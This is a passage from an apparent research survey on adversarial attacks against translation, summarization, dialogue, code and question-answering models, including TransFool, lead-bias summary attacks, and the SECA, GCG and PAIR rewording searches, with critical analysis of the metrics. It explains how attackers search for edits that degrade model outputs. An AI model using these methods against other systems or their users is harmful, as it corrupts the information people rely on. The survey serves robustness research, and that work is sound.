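In a German example, the attack caused no new translation errors. It replaced "devices" with "vehicles", "controversial" with "unjustified", "state" with "city" and "outdated" with "clearer". The model translated all four new words correctly, and the only other change in its output was a different, equally good translation of "America's major roads". The translations before and after the attack had the same serious error, because both left out that the equipment tracks the miles people drive.

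Another edit, which changed "planners are experimenting with giving drivers different choices" to the past tense, may even have improved the translation. The German changed tense too, and its word for "choices" changed from "Wahlen", which can also mean elections, to the clearer "Wahlmöglichkeiten".

TransFool caused a more serious translation error in mBART50. The input was two sentences about a man in a wingsuit flying past the Monserrate Sanctuary and the spectators who gathered there. When the attack changed the sanctuary's name to "Interesserrage", the French translation left out the whole first sentence, which described the flight.

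To find out how common real failures were, Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the French outputs back into English. The average BLEURT similarity between a source sentence and its back-translation was 0.81 for original sentences and 0.73 for edited ones. This drop of about 10% suggests that the edits made translation worse, although the backward model may have caused part of it. The drop also suggests that the 57% loss of BLEU greatly overstates the damage, because BLEU also falls when a translation is harmlessly reworded or correctly translates a changed word.

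### Transfer to other models and languages

Attacks on mBART50 worked better when they used Marian's gradients than when they used mBART50's own. The attacker still submitted about 27 edited versions of each sentence to mBART50 to see when the translation's BLEU score had fallen far enough. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which uses only the model's outputs, needed 1,423 queries per sentence and succeeded on 56.21% of sentences.

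Edits also transferred between target languages. Edits found using Marian's English-French model succeeded against its English-German model on 66.22% of sentences, and the success rate in the other direction was 60.53%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that translation models share failure modes.

Changes in meaning would produce the same pattern. Replacing "outdated" with "clearer" requires a different translation in every language, so even a perfect translator would get a lower BLEU score against the original reference. Testing transfer only on edits that pass an equivalence check would distinguish the two explanations.

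### Keywords and probability distributions

The keyword attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues uses similar language-model embeddings and projection but tries to make a chosen word appear in the translation. In each round, it finds the position where the word is closest to being the model's first choice. It succeeded on more than 75% of sentences in every setting. It inserted "guerre" (war) into 99.29% of French translations and "Krieg" into 83.84% of German ones.

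Some attacks counted as successful do not cause a translation error. When the target keyword was "programme", the attack changed "additional bureaucracy" to the misspelled "additional workforc". The model then translated "rescue package" as "programme de sauvetage" instead of "plan de sauvetage", but both are good translations. In this setting, the keyword was the model's second-ranked word for its position, which is often a synonym of the first. Inserting "guerre" ("war") is a harder test, but the evaluation does not check whether the edits had added a reference to war to the source.

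*A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that learns a probability for every possible token at every position, rather than moving embeddings towards one sentence. During the search, the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings, so gradients can adjust the probabilities directly. The attack then draws 100 sentences from these probabilities and keeps the one with the lowest translation score.

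The attack more than halved BLEU for 65% to 73% of sentences, with an average source similarity of at least 0.85. One edit changed "the Migration and Integration working group" to "the Migration and Integration working Players", and the German translation left the whole phrase in English. That is a poor translation, but the edited phrase makes so little sense that it is hard to say what a good one would be.

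### Random errors in newer models

The weakness that Belinkov and Bisk found is now much smaller. Peters and Martins compared OPUS, a family of conventional models for single language pairs, with three newer systems: NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages; Tower, a large language model trained further for translation; and GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. The table shows how many COMET points each would lose when translating from English to French if every word contained a random error of the given kind.

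| Model | Swapped letters | Missing letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 71.02 | 64.33 | 47.42 | 73.35 |
| NLLB | 21.81 | 21.56 | 3.60 | 25.07 |
| Tower | 18.70 | 18.64 | 2.88 | 27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.46 | 7.32 | 1.32 | 8.17 |

None of the open models had special training against errors, and size alone does not explain the improvement. Two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters behaved very differently, and the quality of one fell almost as much as that of OPUS. GPT-3.5 also did worse in Korean, where swapped keystrokes lowered its score for translation into English by 20.89 points.

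NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept writing fluent text as the number of errors grew, even when their translations got worse. Readers who don't know the source language may therefore not notice the damage.

The newer models were also more robust to real errors. Peters and Martins translated social media posts and manually corrected versions of them, then estimated how much the errors lowered translation quality. From English to German, OPUS lost 6.54 points and GPT-3.5 lost 1.15. Correcting artificial errors before translation raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half of the words contained an error. The same step made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse.

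GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and later models probably handle typing errors at least as well. But random tests cover very few of the possible edits. In a sentence of 20 five-letter words, each word can stay as it is or contain one of four swaps, which gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. A random test measures the average result over a few of these, so it can miss the most damaging versions, which an attacker would look for.

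Random and searched edits did similar damage to fragile models. The distinction matters more for a model that translates almost every randomly edited sentence well. TransFool's results on Google Translate in 2023 suggest that searched word replacements could still damage a commercial system's output, but many of the edits change the meaning, so it is uncertain how many of the failures are real. Measuring this weakness in a current model would require searching against that model for edits that people judge to keep the meaning.

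### Wrong meanings in retrieved material

Some language-model translators look up information about difficult phrases and add it to the prompt. Errors can then enter the translation through the retrieved text, even if nobody edits the source text. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with idioms in ten language pairs. For each idiom, the translator was given the correct meaning, one of several altered meanings or no meaning.

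Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each translation from 0 to 3 on how well it conveyed the idiom's meaning. The table gives the average ratings, with examples for the Finnish "kankkulan kaivoon", which means "down the drain". Qwen3-8B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

| Supplied meaning | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
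| None | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct, in the wrong order | drain the down | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal translation | to Kankkula's well | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered literal translation | to Kankkula's house | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models were good at ignoring scrambled word order but often used a false meaning supplied to them, and reasoning made this worse. They often identified the contradiction between the supplied meaning and the source in their written reasoning, but still followed the supplied meaning in the translation. Sun and colleagues found similar trends with Claude Sonnet 4 on three collections of idioms.

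COMET did not detect the problem. When Qwen2.5-7B was given the opposite of an idiom's meaning, its COMET score was 66.4, slightly higher than the 65.3 it scored when given no meaning. An idiom is a small part of a sentence, so a translation can reverse the idiom's meaning and still resemble the reference.

These tests do not meet the two-sided definition because the false meaning changes the information the model receives. A human translator with a faulty dictionary could make the same mistake. But the source sentence has only one correct meaning, and the models translated it better without the false information.

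Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that paired an opposite meaning with the correct translation. When the model was given an opposite meaning for French idioms, the share of translations that used that meaning fell from 68% to 11%, and the average rating rose from 0.7 to 1.8. The model also became less likely to use correct information, and its rating when given the correct meaning fell from 2.5 to 2.2.

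## Attacks on summarization, dialogue and code generation

Unlike a translation, a summary should leave out most of its source, so a summary that loses a sentence after the input is edited may still be good. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, points out that replies in a conversation can be completely different from each other and all be good, so success and failure are not clearly defined for dialogue. Programs are easier to judge because two programs are equivalent if they do the same thing, and anyone can run a translated program to see whether it works.

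### One changed word in a news story

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, attacked news summarizers by replacing the words most important to the model. At each step, a transformer's decoder gives every source token an attention weight, and the attack picks the word containing the token with the highest weight. It skips the names of people and places to avoid changing facts. BART generates ten possible replacements, excluding antonyms, and the attack uses the replacement whose embedding is best aligned with the direction that makes the reference summary less likely.

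The attack changed one word in the short Gigaword texts and 5% of the tokens in CNN and Daily Mail articles, which average about 700 words. The summarizer SSTIA lost 4.01 points of ROUGE-1 (shared words) on Gigaword, about 10% of its score. Another summarizer, R3F, lost an average of 7.33 ROUGE points on the longer articles, about a fifth of its score.

In one Gigaword text, Barack Obama was imploring voters to support "his government's economic policies". After the attack changed "government" to "party", BART generated a summary in which Obama "urges voters to back gop economic policies". The edit changes the meaning slightly, but the summary is wrong for both versions because Obama was a Democrat and the GOP is the Republican Party.

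Other examples show less damage. When "spokesman" became "spokesperson", SSTIA's summary changed from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Fidel Ramos was the president, so the new summary reports the same event. In a story about a fire near the Sun Valley ski area, the attack changed "wildfire" to "bonfire", and the new summary mentioned a "bonfire" near a "california ski resort". "Bonfire" is faithful to the edited text, but "california" is made up, since the resort is in Idaho.

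The human evaluation did not establish how often the edits kept the meaning. Raters gave the edited Gigaword texts 4.1 out of 5 for "semantic" correctness, compared with 4.4 for the originals. Since even the originals lost marks, the raters seem to have judged whether each text made sense on its own, and an edited text can make sense while meaning something different from the original.

Chen and colleagues examined 50 of the worse summaries and found that the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals. Unexpected words in a summary also tended to be words that often appear with the replacement. "Party" appears with "gop" six times as often as "government" does, which may explain the Obama error.

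Their defence, dual augmentation, varies the training data on both sides of the model. The encoder receives attacked articles and articles with typing errors, paired with the original summaries. On the decoder's side, the method builds a second version of each summary word by averaging the embeddings of all the words the model considers likely there. It then mixes the two versions at a randomly chosen layer:

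$$\tilde{h} = \lambda h + (1 - \lambda)\hat{h}$$

Here *h* is the decoder's internal representation of the real summary, ĥ is its representation of the averaged version, and λ is 0.7. The training also penalizes differences between the model's predictions for the ordinary and altered versions.

On attacked Gigaword texts, this raised ROUGE-1 from BART's 35.23 to 38.15 and QuestEval from 22.37 to 28.17. The test edits came from the same attack as the training examples. Without the attacked articles in training, ROUGE-1 was 36.71, so those articles accounted for about half of the gain. Training on them may also have made the model insensitive to some changes in meaning. For the text with the bonfire, the new model still wrote "wildfire". The real event was a wildfire, and a reader might guess this from the evacuations, but the edited text no longer mentioned one.

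### Pushing the first sentence out of a summary

News articles usually put the most important information first, and summarizers learn to rely on the opening sentences, a tendency called lead bias. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) used lead bias to attack models that summarize several documents at once. They edited the first two or three sentences of the first document and checked whether those sentences still appeared in the summary.

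The table gives the percentage of summaries that included the opening sentences. The news articles come from the Multi-News collection, and the chatbots are versions from 2024 or earlier.

| Edit | BART | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Letters swapped | 26.7 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Look-alike letters | 14.4 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
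| Synonyms | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Whole words in look-alike characters | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| Sentence paraphrased | 13.8 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Sentence moved to the end | 20.2 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| First document moved to the end | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

Synonyms and swapped letters had little effect on the chatbots, but writing whole words in look-alike characters often made them leave the edited sentences out of their summaries. Such an edit doesn't change what the correct summary should be. However, if the check relies on matching words, it could also count a sentence as left out when the summary includes it in ordinary letters.

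Omitting a document's first sentence damages a summary only if a good summary needs its content. Articles about the same event often open with the same facts, and a summary can take them from any of the articles. Moving a document to the end may just make the model use another article's opening. The result shows that the model depends on document order, but the new summary could be as good as the old one.

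The ROUGE scores are better evidence of damage because they compare the summary with a reference. When the first document was moved to the end, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.325 to 0.190 for BART and from 0.41 to 0.12 for T5, another summarizer. The order of the documents should rarely affect what a summary needs to include, so drops this large suggest that the summaries left out important content. Thota and Nilizadeh report these scores for the older summarizers but not for the chatbots.

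Whether an omission matters also depends on the summary's purpose. Thota and Nilizadeh imagine someone who plants a false story in several foreign news outlets and edits it so that a fact-checking service's summaries leave it out. The fact-checkers need to see the false claim, so a summary without it is much less informative to them, even if it covers the rest of the news well.

### Training against wrong names and numbers

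A summarizer can also confuse facts when nobody has edited the article. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FRSUM*, measured this by giving the model an article and the beginning of its reference summary, up to a name or number. They compared the probability of the correct continuation with the probabilities of every other name or number in the article. They counted the attack as successful if a wrong name or number was more likely than the correct one at any step. On XSum, the attack succeeded against BART for 25.0% of names and 31.6% of numbers.

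These rates may be too high. If an XSum reference contains a name that isn't in the article, a model that prefers a name from the article fails the test for a sensible reason.

FRSUM trains the model to resist such confusion. It first shifts the encoder's representation of the article, *h*, in the direction that makes the correct name or number less likely:

$$\hat{h} = h + \tau\, \frac{\nabla_h \ell_s}{\lVert \nabla_h \ell_s \rVert}$$

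Here $\ell_s$ is the negative log probability of the correct name or number *s*, and τ sets the size of the shift, which grows during training to at most 0.5. The words of the article don't change, so there is no edited text for readers to compare with the original in meaning.

With the shifted representation, the model must still prefer the correct answer to each wrong answer $s^a$ by a margin γ. For a single step, the loss is

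$$\max_{s^a}\; \max\left(0,\; \log p(s^a) - \log p(s) + \gamma\right)$$

Suppose the correct name has a probability of 0.5, the most likely wrong name has 0.3, and γ is 1. The loss is then −1.20 + 0.69 + 1, or 0.49, so training continues to widen the gap between the two probabilities even though the correct name already has the higher one.

Two annotators counted the factual errors in 100 T5 summaries from each of two datasets. FRSUM reduced the errors by 10.6% on XSum (from 103.5 to 92.5) and by 41.7% on CNN and Daily Mail (from 30.0 to 17.5). Errors that introduced names from outside the article did not decrease, which makes sense because the wrong answers in training all came from the article. The shift itself added little to the effect on XSum, where the attack on names and numbers succeeded in 37.3% of cases with ordinary T5, 36.2% after training without the shift and 35.7% after training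 with it.

### Replies that should change and replies that should not

*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses two kinds of edit. "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases and grammar errors, keep the meaning of a message. "Should-Change" edits alter it, by adding "not" or changing "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu".

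They tested models trained on technical support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. Their main measure, F1, compares the technical verbs ("install") and nouns ("root") in the model's reply with those in the human reply. The table gives the results for one model, VHRED, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column compares the embeddings of the model's replies before and after the edit.

| Edit | Verb F1 | Noun F1 | Similarity of replies |
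|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase written by a model | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| "Not" added | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Antonyms | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Paraphrases lowered both F1 scores by more than a quarter. Some of the drop may come from information lost in the paraphrases, since human raters gave them 3.26 out of 5 for quality.

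The F1 scores hardly moved when the edit reversed a message's meaning, and Niu and Bansal conclude that the model ignored the edit. But the replies changed about as much as they did after a harmless word swap. The F1 scores were also very low from the start, and because they compare each new reply with the human reply to the original message, they can't show whether the model took the word "not" into account.

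Another of their tests gives clearer evidence of over-stability. Two copies of a model had to chat to find the one entry that appeared in both of their private lists. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% of the time when random words replaced everything except the names of list entries. The models were evidently using only the names in each message.

In adversarial training, "Should-Change" edits need a different loss because the old reply no longer fits the edited message. For a message *s*, its edited version *a* and the old reply *t*, Niu and Bansal added the term

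$$\max\left(0,\; M + \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid s)\right)$$

which penalizes the model unless the old reply is less likely after the edited message by a margin *M* of 0.1. Training on negated messages lowered verb F1 on such messages from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended. However, people who compared replies to ordinary messages preferred the original model in 41% of cases and the retrained one in 34%. Training on all the "Should-Not-Change" edits together worked better. It raised verb F1 on ordinary messages to 6.74, and people preferred its replies in 49% of cases and the original model's in 28%.

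### Longer and less relevant replies

*Say What I Want* (2019) describes a search for inputs that make a dialogue model give a chosen reply. The paper does not consider this a true attack, because the inputs need not resemble any original message.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation*, edited only the latest message in a conversation. A small edit often has little effect because the model also reads the earlier messages, so their attack, DGSlow, seeks replies that are long as well as unlike the reference. It replaces up to five words with suggestions from a language model and keeps the edited messages *x′* with the highest values of

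$$\varphi(x') = \frac{|f(x')|}{\sum_t p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

The ratio divides the number of tokens in the new reply by the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities. The conversation history stays fixed. An edit counts as successful if the embeddings of the original and edited messages have a similarity above 0.7 and the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR falls by any amount.

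| Model and dataset | Reply length | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Empathetic Dialogues | 14.7 → 34.3 | 8.04 → 4.22 | 11.13 → 8.11 | 98.4% |
| T5, Empathetic Dialogues | 15.2 → 38.8 | 7.73 → 4.02 | 11.31 → 6.10 | 94.2% |
| DialoGPT, Blended Skill Talk | 16.1 → 25.5 | 14.54 → 9.14 | 19.42 → 17.03 | 71.4% |
| DialoGPT, Empathetic Dialogues | 14.5 → 24.7 | 9.24 → 8.93 | 13.10 → 12.12 | 69.8% |

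The replies became longer, but the success rates overstate the loss of quality. In the last row, the attack "succeeded" on 69.8% of messages, while BLEU fell by only 0.31 points. With a threshold of zero, even harmless rewordings would count as successes about half the time if they were equally likely to raise and lower the scores. Extra length also lowers BLEU, even if the added sentence is sensible.

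In one published example, the user described how to cook salmon. DialoGPT's original reply was "I'm not sure what to eat, I'm not a big fish fan", which contradicted its earlier statement in the conversation that it loved fish. The edit changed "Sear" to "Cook" and "some rosemary" to "little rosemary". The new reply described the dish as wonderful, included a question about side dishes and mentioned asparagus. It is much better than the original reply, though Li and colleagues present it as lengthy and irrelevant.

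Another example shows a real failure. The user wrote about a family whose members ate mostly fish and were over six feet tall. After three small replacements, the model answered that its "parents are over meaning feet" and asked whether the user liked to talk on IRC, a chat network mentioned earlier in the conversation.

### Programs that behave the same

Renaming a variable from "number" to "size" throughout a program doesn't change the program's results, provided nothing else in it is already called "size", because a variable's name is just a label for a stored value. A correct translation of the renamed program into another programming language may contain the new name, but it must still do the same thing.

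Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, distinguish a program's behaviour from what a human reader can learn from its code. Renaming a function from "count" to "f" keeps its behaviour but removes a clue about its purpose. Losing that clue matters little for translation, but a lot for a model describing the function in English.

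They therefore left names alone and used four other edits: replacing a for loop with an equivalent while loop, expanding "a += b" to "a = a + b", negating a condition and swapping its two branches, and rewriting "a > b" as "b < a". Even these edits can change what a program does. In Python, "a += b" changes an existing list, whereas "a = a + b" creates a new one, which can matter if another variable refers to the old list. Yang and colleagues also required every edited program to pass the same tests as the original.

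Tests can measure the damage too. A translation passes if it gives the right output for every test case, however much its wording differs from a reference. The attack tries the edited versions of each program, and the program fails if the translation of any version fails a test. The clean pass rate is the share of programs that pass before editing, and the robust pass rate is the share that still pass under attack. The robustness drop is

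$$\text{RD} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust pass rate}}{\text{clean pass rate}}$$

Suppose a model translates 200 programs, and 160 of the translations pass their tests normally but only 120 pass under attack. The pass rate falls from 80% to 60%, so the robustness drop is 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%. This is the relative decrease in score, measured with test results instead of text similarity. It can still miss errors, because a translation may pass every test and fail on an untested input.

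Ten code models from 2023 or earlier performed 18% to 43% worse under the attack when translating Java to Python, and 14% to 47% worse when translating Python to Java. In one case, CodeT5 produced code with syntax errors after the attack replaced one kind of loop with another. Yang and colleagues also found that training methods meant to improve robustness helped more against changes to words than against changes to syntax.

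### Large language models and older code models

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, December 2025) compared six large language models with these older models on the same benchmark, using 200 test examples and five ways of prompting. The table gives pass rates and drops averaged over the prompts, so a drop may differ slightly from the one calculated from the two pass rates beside it.

| Model | Java to Python: clean | Edited | Drop | Python to Java: clean | Edited | Drop |
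|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% | 79.6% | 7.8% | 80.3% | 74.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% | 76.0% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 6.6% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 78.4% | 11.8% | 82.1% | 74.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | 73.9% | 13.3% | 79.5% | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 | 88.0% | 76.5% | 13.1% | 55.8% | 38.4% | 38.3% |

Every large model had a smaller drop than the best older model, except Qwen3 when it wrote Java. The models that reason before they answer (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3) had larger drops than the other three.

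Much of Qwen3's trouble with Java came from not following the instruction to write a single static function, which the tests required. Showing it examples reduced the problem. A failed test can therefore result from the wrong answer format rather than an incorrect interpretation of the program.

The comparison may also favour the large models. The older models' scores come from earlier papers, and the large models were tested on edited programs from the released benchmark, without a new search for the edits that would hurt each of them most.

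Wu and colleagues' second comparison, on translation from Java to C#, is less useful for judging robustness. One of its edits deletes part of the program, which can change what a correct translation should do. The main measure is BLEU, and some large models scored below 20 on unedited programs, compared with an average of 79 for older models trained on the dataset used.

### Renamed variables in recent tests

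Renaming variables can still cause failures in newer models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict a program's output. GPT-5.2 was right 99.24% of the time on the original programs, but only about 76.4% after variables were renamed or the code was edited in other ways that kept its behaviour. Most of the other models lost much less accuracy. Predicting an output is a different task from translation, but the result shows that a nearly perfect score on ordinary programs does not guarantee robustness.

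When an attack renames parts of a program, the choice of new names can affect the results. If it replaces a clear name with a random string, human programmers would struggle too. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair faulty programs, therefore uses names that a developer might choose. Altered names, formatting and comments can also worsen the output of models that write code from a description, according to earlier work cited in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026).

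Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models that read a chip design and write assertions, which are statements that the design should satisfy. Adding parentheses that did not change the design's logic made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 27.0% of the other's. For the second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, renaming broke 19.5% of the correct answers but corrected more answers than it broke. Average accuracy therefore rose, and a robustness drop calculated from it would be negative. Yang and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because a program that fails before the edit still counts as a failure afterward.

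## Attacks on large language models that answer questions

When a question has a known answer, a model's response is almost as easy to score as a program, which either passes its tests or fails them. An attacker can reword a general-knowledge question and check whether the model still picks the right option. If the model has to answer from a document, the attacker can reword only the question and check whether the answer still agrees with the document.

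### How SECA searches for a rewording

Liang and colleagues designed SECA for multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. The attack takes the wrong option that the model considers most likely and looks for a rewording that makes the model choose it. With $x_0$ as the original question, $x$ as a rewording and $y^*$ as the letter of the wrong option, the search tries to solve

$$\max_x\; \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1$$

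SE is 1 if the checker, a language model, finds that the rewording meets all five conditions for equivalence.

Each round of SECA starts from the three most damaging versions of the question found so far. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each. SECA measures the attacked model's probability of the wrong letter for all nine and keeps those with a higher probability than the current best version. GPT-4.1-Mini then removes the rewordings that change the meaning. It costs more per call than GPT-4.1-Nano, so it checks only rewordings that would improve the attack. Thirty rounds allow up to 270 rewordings of one question. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients, so SECA also works on some commercial models.

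### SECA's results

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Liang and colleagues kept a question only if every attacked model gave its highest probability to the correct option, which left 347 questions in 16 subjects. The attacked model answered each prompt 30 times with random sampling. An attack succeeded if at least one answer chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that another model, GPT-4.1, classified as false or as misrepresenting the question.

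Even without rewording, Llama-3-3B failed at least once on 48.2% of the questions, compared with 80.3% when they were reworded. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 10.2% and 36.9%. A small chance of error adds up over repeated attempts. If a model gets a question wrong 2% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

The paper also reports success rates for a single attempt. The table averages the paper's results over the 16 subjects, so its figures for 30 attempts differ slightly from those above. GPT-4 answered only the first 30% of the questions.

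| Model | Unedited, 1 attempt | Unedited, 30 attempts | SECA, 1 attempt | SECA, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4.4% | 47.2% | 22.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.4% | 6.5% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.1% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.6% | 5.0% | 24.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 5.9% | 28.5% | 33.6% |

The results for the GPT models are the most convincing because these models almost never failed on the original wording, even in 30 attempts, but failed on 18% to 29% of the reworded questions at the first attempt. On questions about US history, SECA raised GPT-4o-Mini's log probability for the wrong letter by an average of 12.45. This made the letter about 255,000 times as likely, though its initial probability was tiny.

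The unedited question is a better comparison than the other attack in the study, GCG, which appended meaningless tokens. With Llama-3-3B, GCG succeeded on only 6.3% of questions, far below the rate for unedited questions. Its starting suffix made the wrong letter less likely, and the search never fully reversed that drop.

Liang and colleagues found that SECA's rewordings were longer than the original questions and used more varied words, which they suggested may obscure the question's meaning. But they instructed the proposer to write in styles such as "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich", so even the rewordings that failed as attacks were probably long and varied. Comparing the successful rewordings with the unsuccessful ones would show whether length itself does damage.

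Some attacks may also have succeeded because the rewording changed the question, since the two human annotators rejected about 23% and 32% of the rewordings that the checker accepted. Other models can help check for this. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, edited MMLU questions and accepted an edit only if one model answered wrongly while two others still answered correctly. They wanted to show that someone could lower one model's rank on a benchmark, but the rule also makes it less likely that the edit changed the correct answer. Without the rule, word and character replacements hurt all three models about equally, with differences rarely above five percentage points.

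### Wrong facts and unfaithful answers

Most of the false explanations were factual errors. To classify them, Liang and colleagues gave each model the reworded question and the wrong answer letter, had it write an explanation, and used GPT-4.1 to label the result. The breakdown therefore describes how models justify a wrong answer they are given, and these errors may differ from the ones they make when they choose the answer themselves.

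A model can make a factual error and still be faithful to its input. The question about the wild progenitor of maize contains no information about maize's ancestry, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training, and a wrong answer doesn't contradict the input. The equation 24 = 2p does determine the answer, so a model that answers 8 contradicts the input. Both errors make the output less informative. SECA's successes can therefore be adversarial examples, but most of them are weak evidence about faithfulness.

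The test format makes errors more likely because the prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the model outputs a letter before any explanation. In the published example, the model chose B (8). Its explanation correctly divided 24 by 2 but then continued through "12/2=6/1=8" to reach the answer it had already given. A model that did the calculation first might have chosen the right letter. Liang and colleagues left the study of models that reason before answering for future work.

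### Rewording only the question

Sharma and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly. Many systems answer questions by looking up documents and passing them to a language model along with the question. In these tests, the model received the same document *c* before and after the edit, so a bad answer could not result from a failed search for documents. The attacker looks for the reworded question

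$$q^* = \underset{q':\, \text{Eq}(q, q') = 1}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid q', c)}\left[H(q', c, y)\right]$$

*H* scores how poorly the document supports the answer *y*, and the expectation averages over the answers the model might give. Eq requires the original question *q* and the reworded question *q′* to entail each other.

The attacks that replace single tokens used embedding similarity during the search because checking entailment for thousands of candidates would take too long. Every finished attack then had to pass an entailment check by a language model, which also judged the answers.

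Three measures summarize the results. Clean accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers faithfully, and adversarial accuracy is the share it still answers faithfully after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially faithful answers that become unfaithful when the question is replaced with an equivalent rewording. If a model answers 40 of 50 questions faithfully and the attack makes 10 of those 40 answers unfaithful, clean accuracy is 80%, adversarial accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%.

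### Replaced tokens and rewritten questions

GCG and AutoDAN replace tokens. GCG uses gradients to choose among replacements that fit the context, while AutoDAN swaps words for synonyms. PAIR and SECA have a language model write whole questions. In PAIR, a judge scores each answer and the attacking model tries again. SECA needed a new goal because these questions have no wrong answer letter to target. When Sharma and colleagues could read the model's probabilities, they made SECA search for the rewording most likely to produce the answer "Unable to answer". SRA only adds up to three tokens after the question.

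The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets. FailSafeQA has questions about long company filings, ANAH-v2 has ordinary documents, and FaithEval has deliberately false documents. The last column averages the results for five open models on all three datasets.

| Attack | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval | Average, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.7% | 2.0% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
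| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| PAIR | 17.0% | 14.3% | 32.1% | 20.7% |
| SECA | 34.0% | 20.4% | 60.7% | 34.5% |
| SRA | 63.6% | 53.1% | 64.3% | 46.8% |

The rewritten questions did more damage than token replacements and usually read more naturally. On FailSafeQA, the questions from GCG had a perplexity of 400 for this model, compared with 72 for those from SECA. But the token attacks faced a stricter limit during the search. GCG's candidates needed a similarity of at least 0.99 to the original, while the threshold for PAIR was 0.8.

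Even the stricter limit allowed edits that may not have kept the question's meaning. GCG changed "the total number of shares of common stock" in one question to "the total number per share of common stock", which might be unclear even to a careful reader. Llama-3.1-8B had answered the original question correctly but replied that it was unable to answer the edited one.

PAIR's instructions partly conflict with the equivalence check, because they suggest adding ambiguity and subtle hints. In one FaithEval example, the document describes a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as a non-infectious, cell-cycle disease, and the original question asks for the best description of it. The rewritten question asks which "specific, modern biological classification" best fits an organism that spreads in this way. The model answered "transmissible cancer", which departs from the document's description,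 but the rewritten question also asks for something different from the original.

SRA had the highest average success rate, but Sharma and colleagues say it is not strictly comparable with the other attacks. It measures how a model reacts to stray text after a question. In one case, the attack added "(a" and the model chose "(c) None of the above" from options it had invented.

### Results on closed models

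For closed models, SECA used only the text of the answers. A judge scored each answer on five criteria, including whether the document supported its claims and whether the answer invented details. The search kept the rewordings whose answers scored worst. The table gives the share of faithful answers.

| Model | FaithEval: original | PAIR | SECA | ANAH-v2: original | PAIR | SECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
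| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 48% | 22% | 100% | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 50% | 42% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
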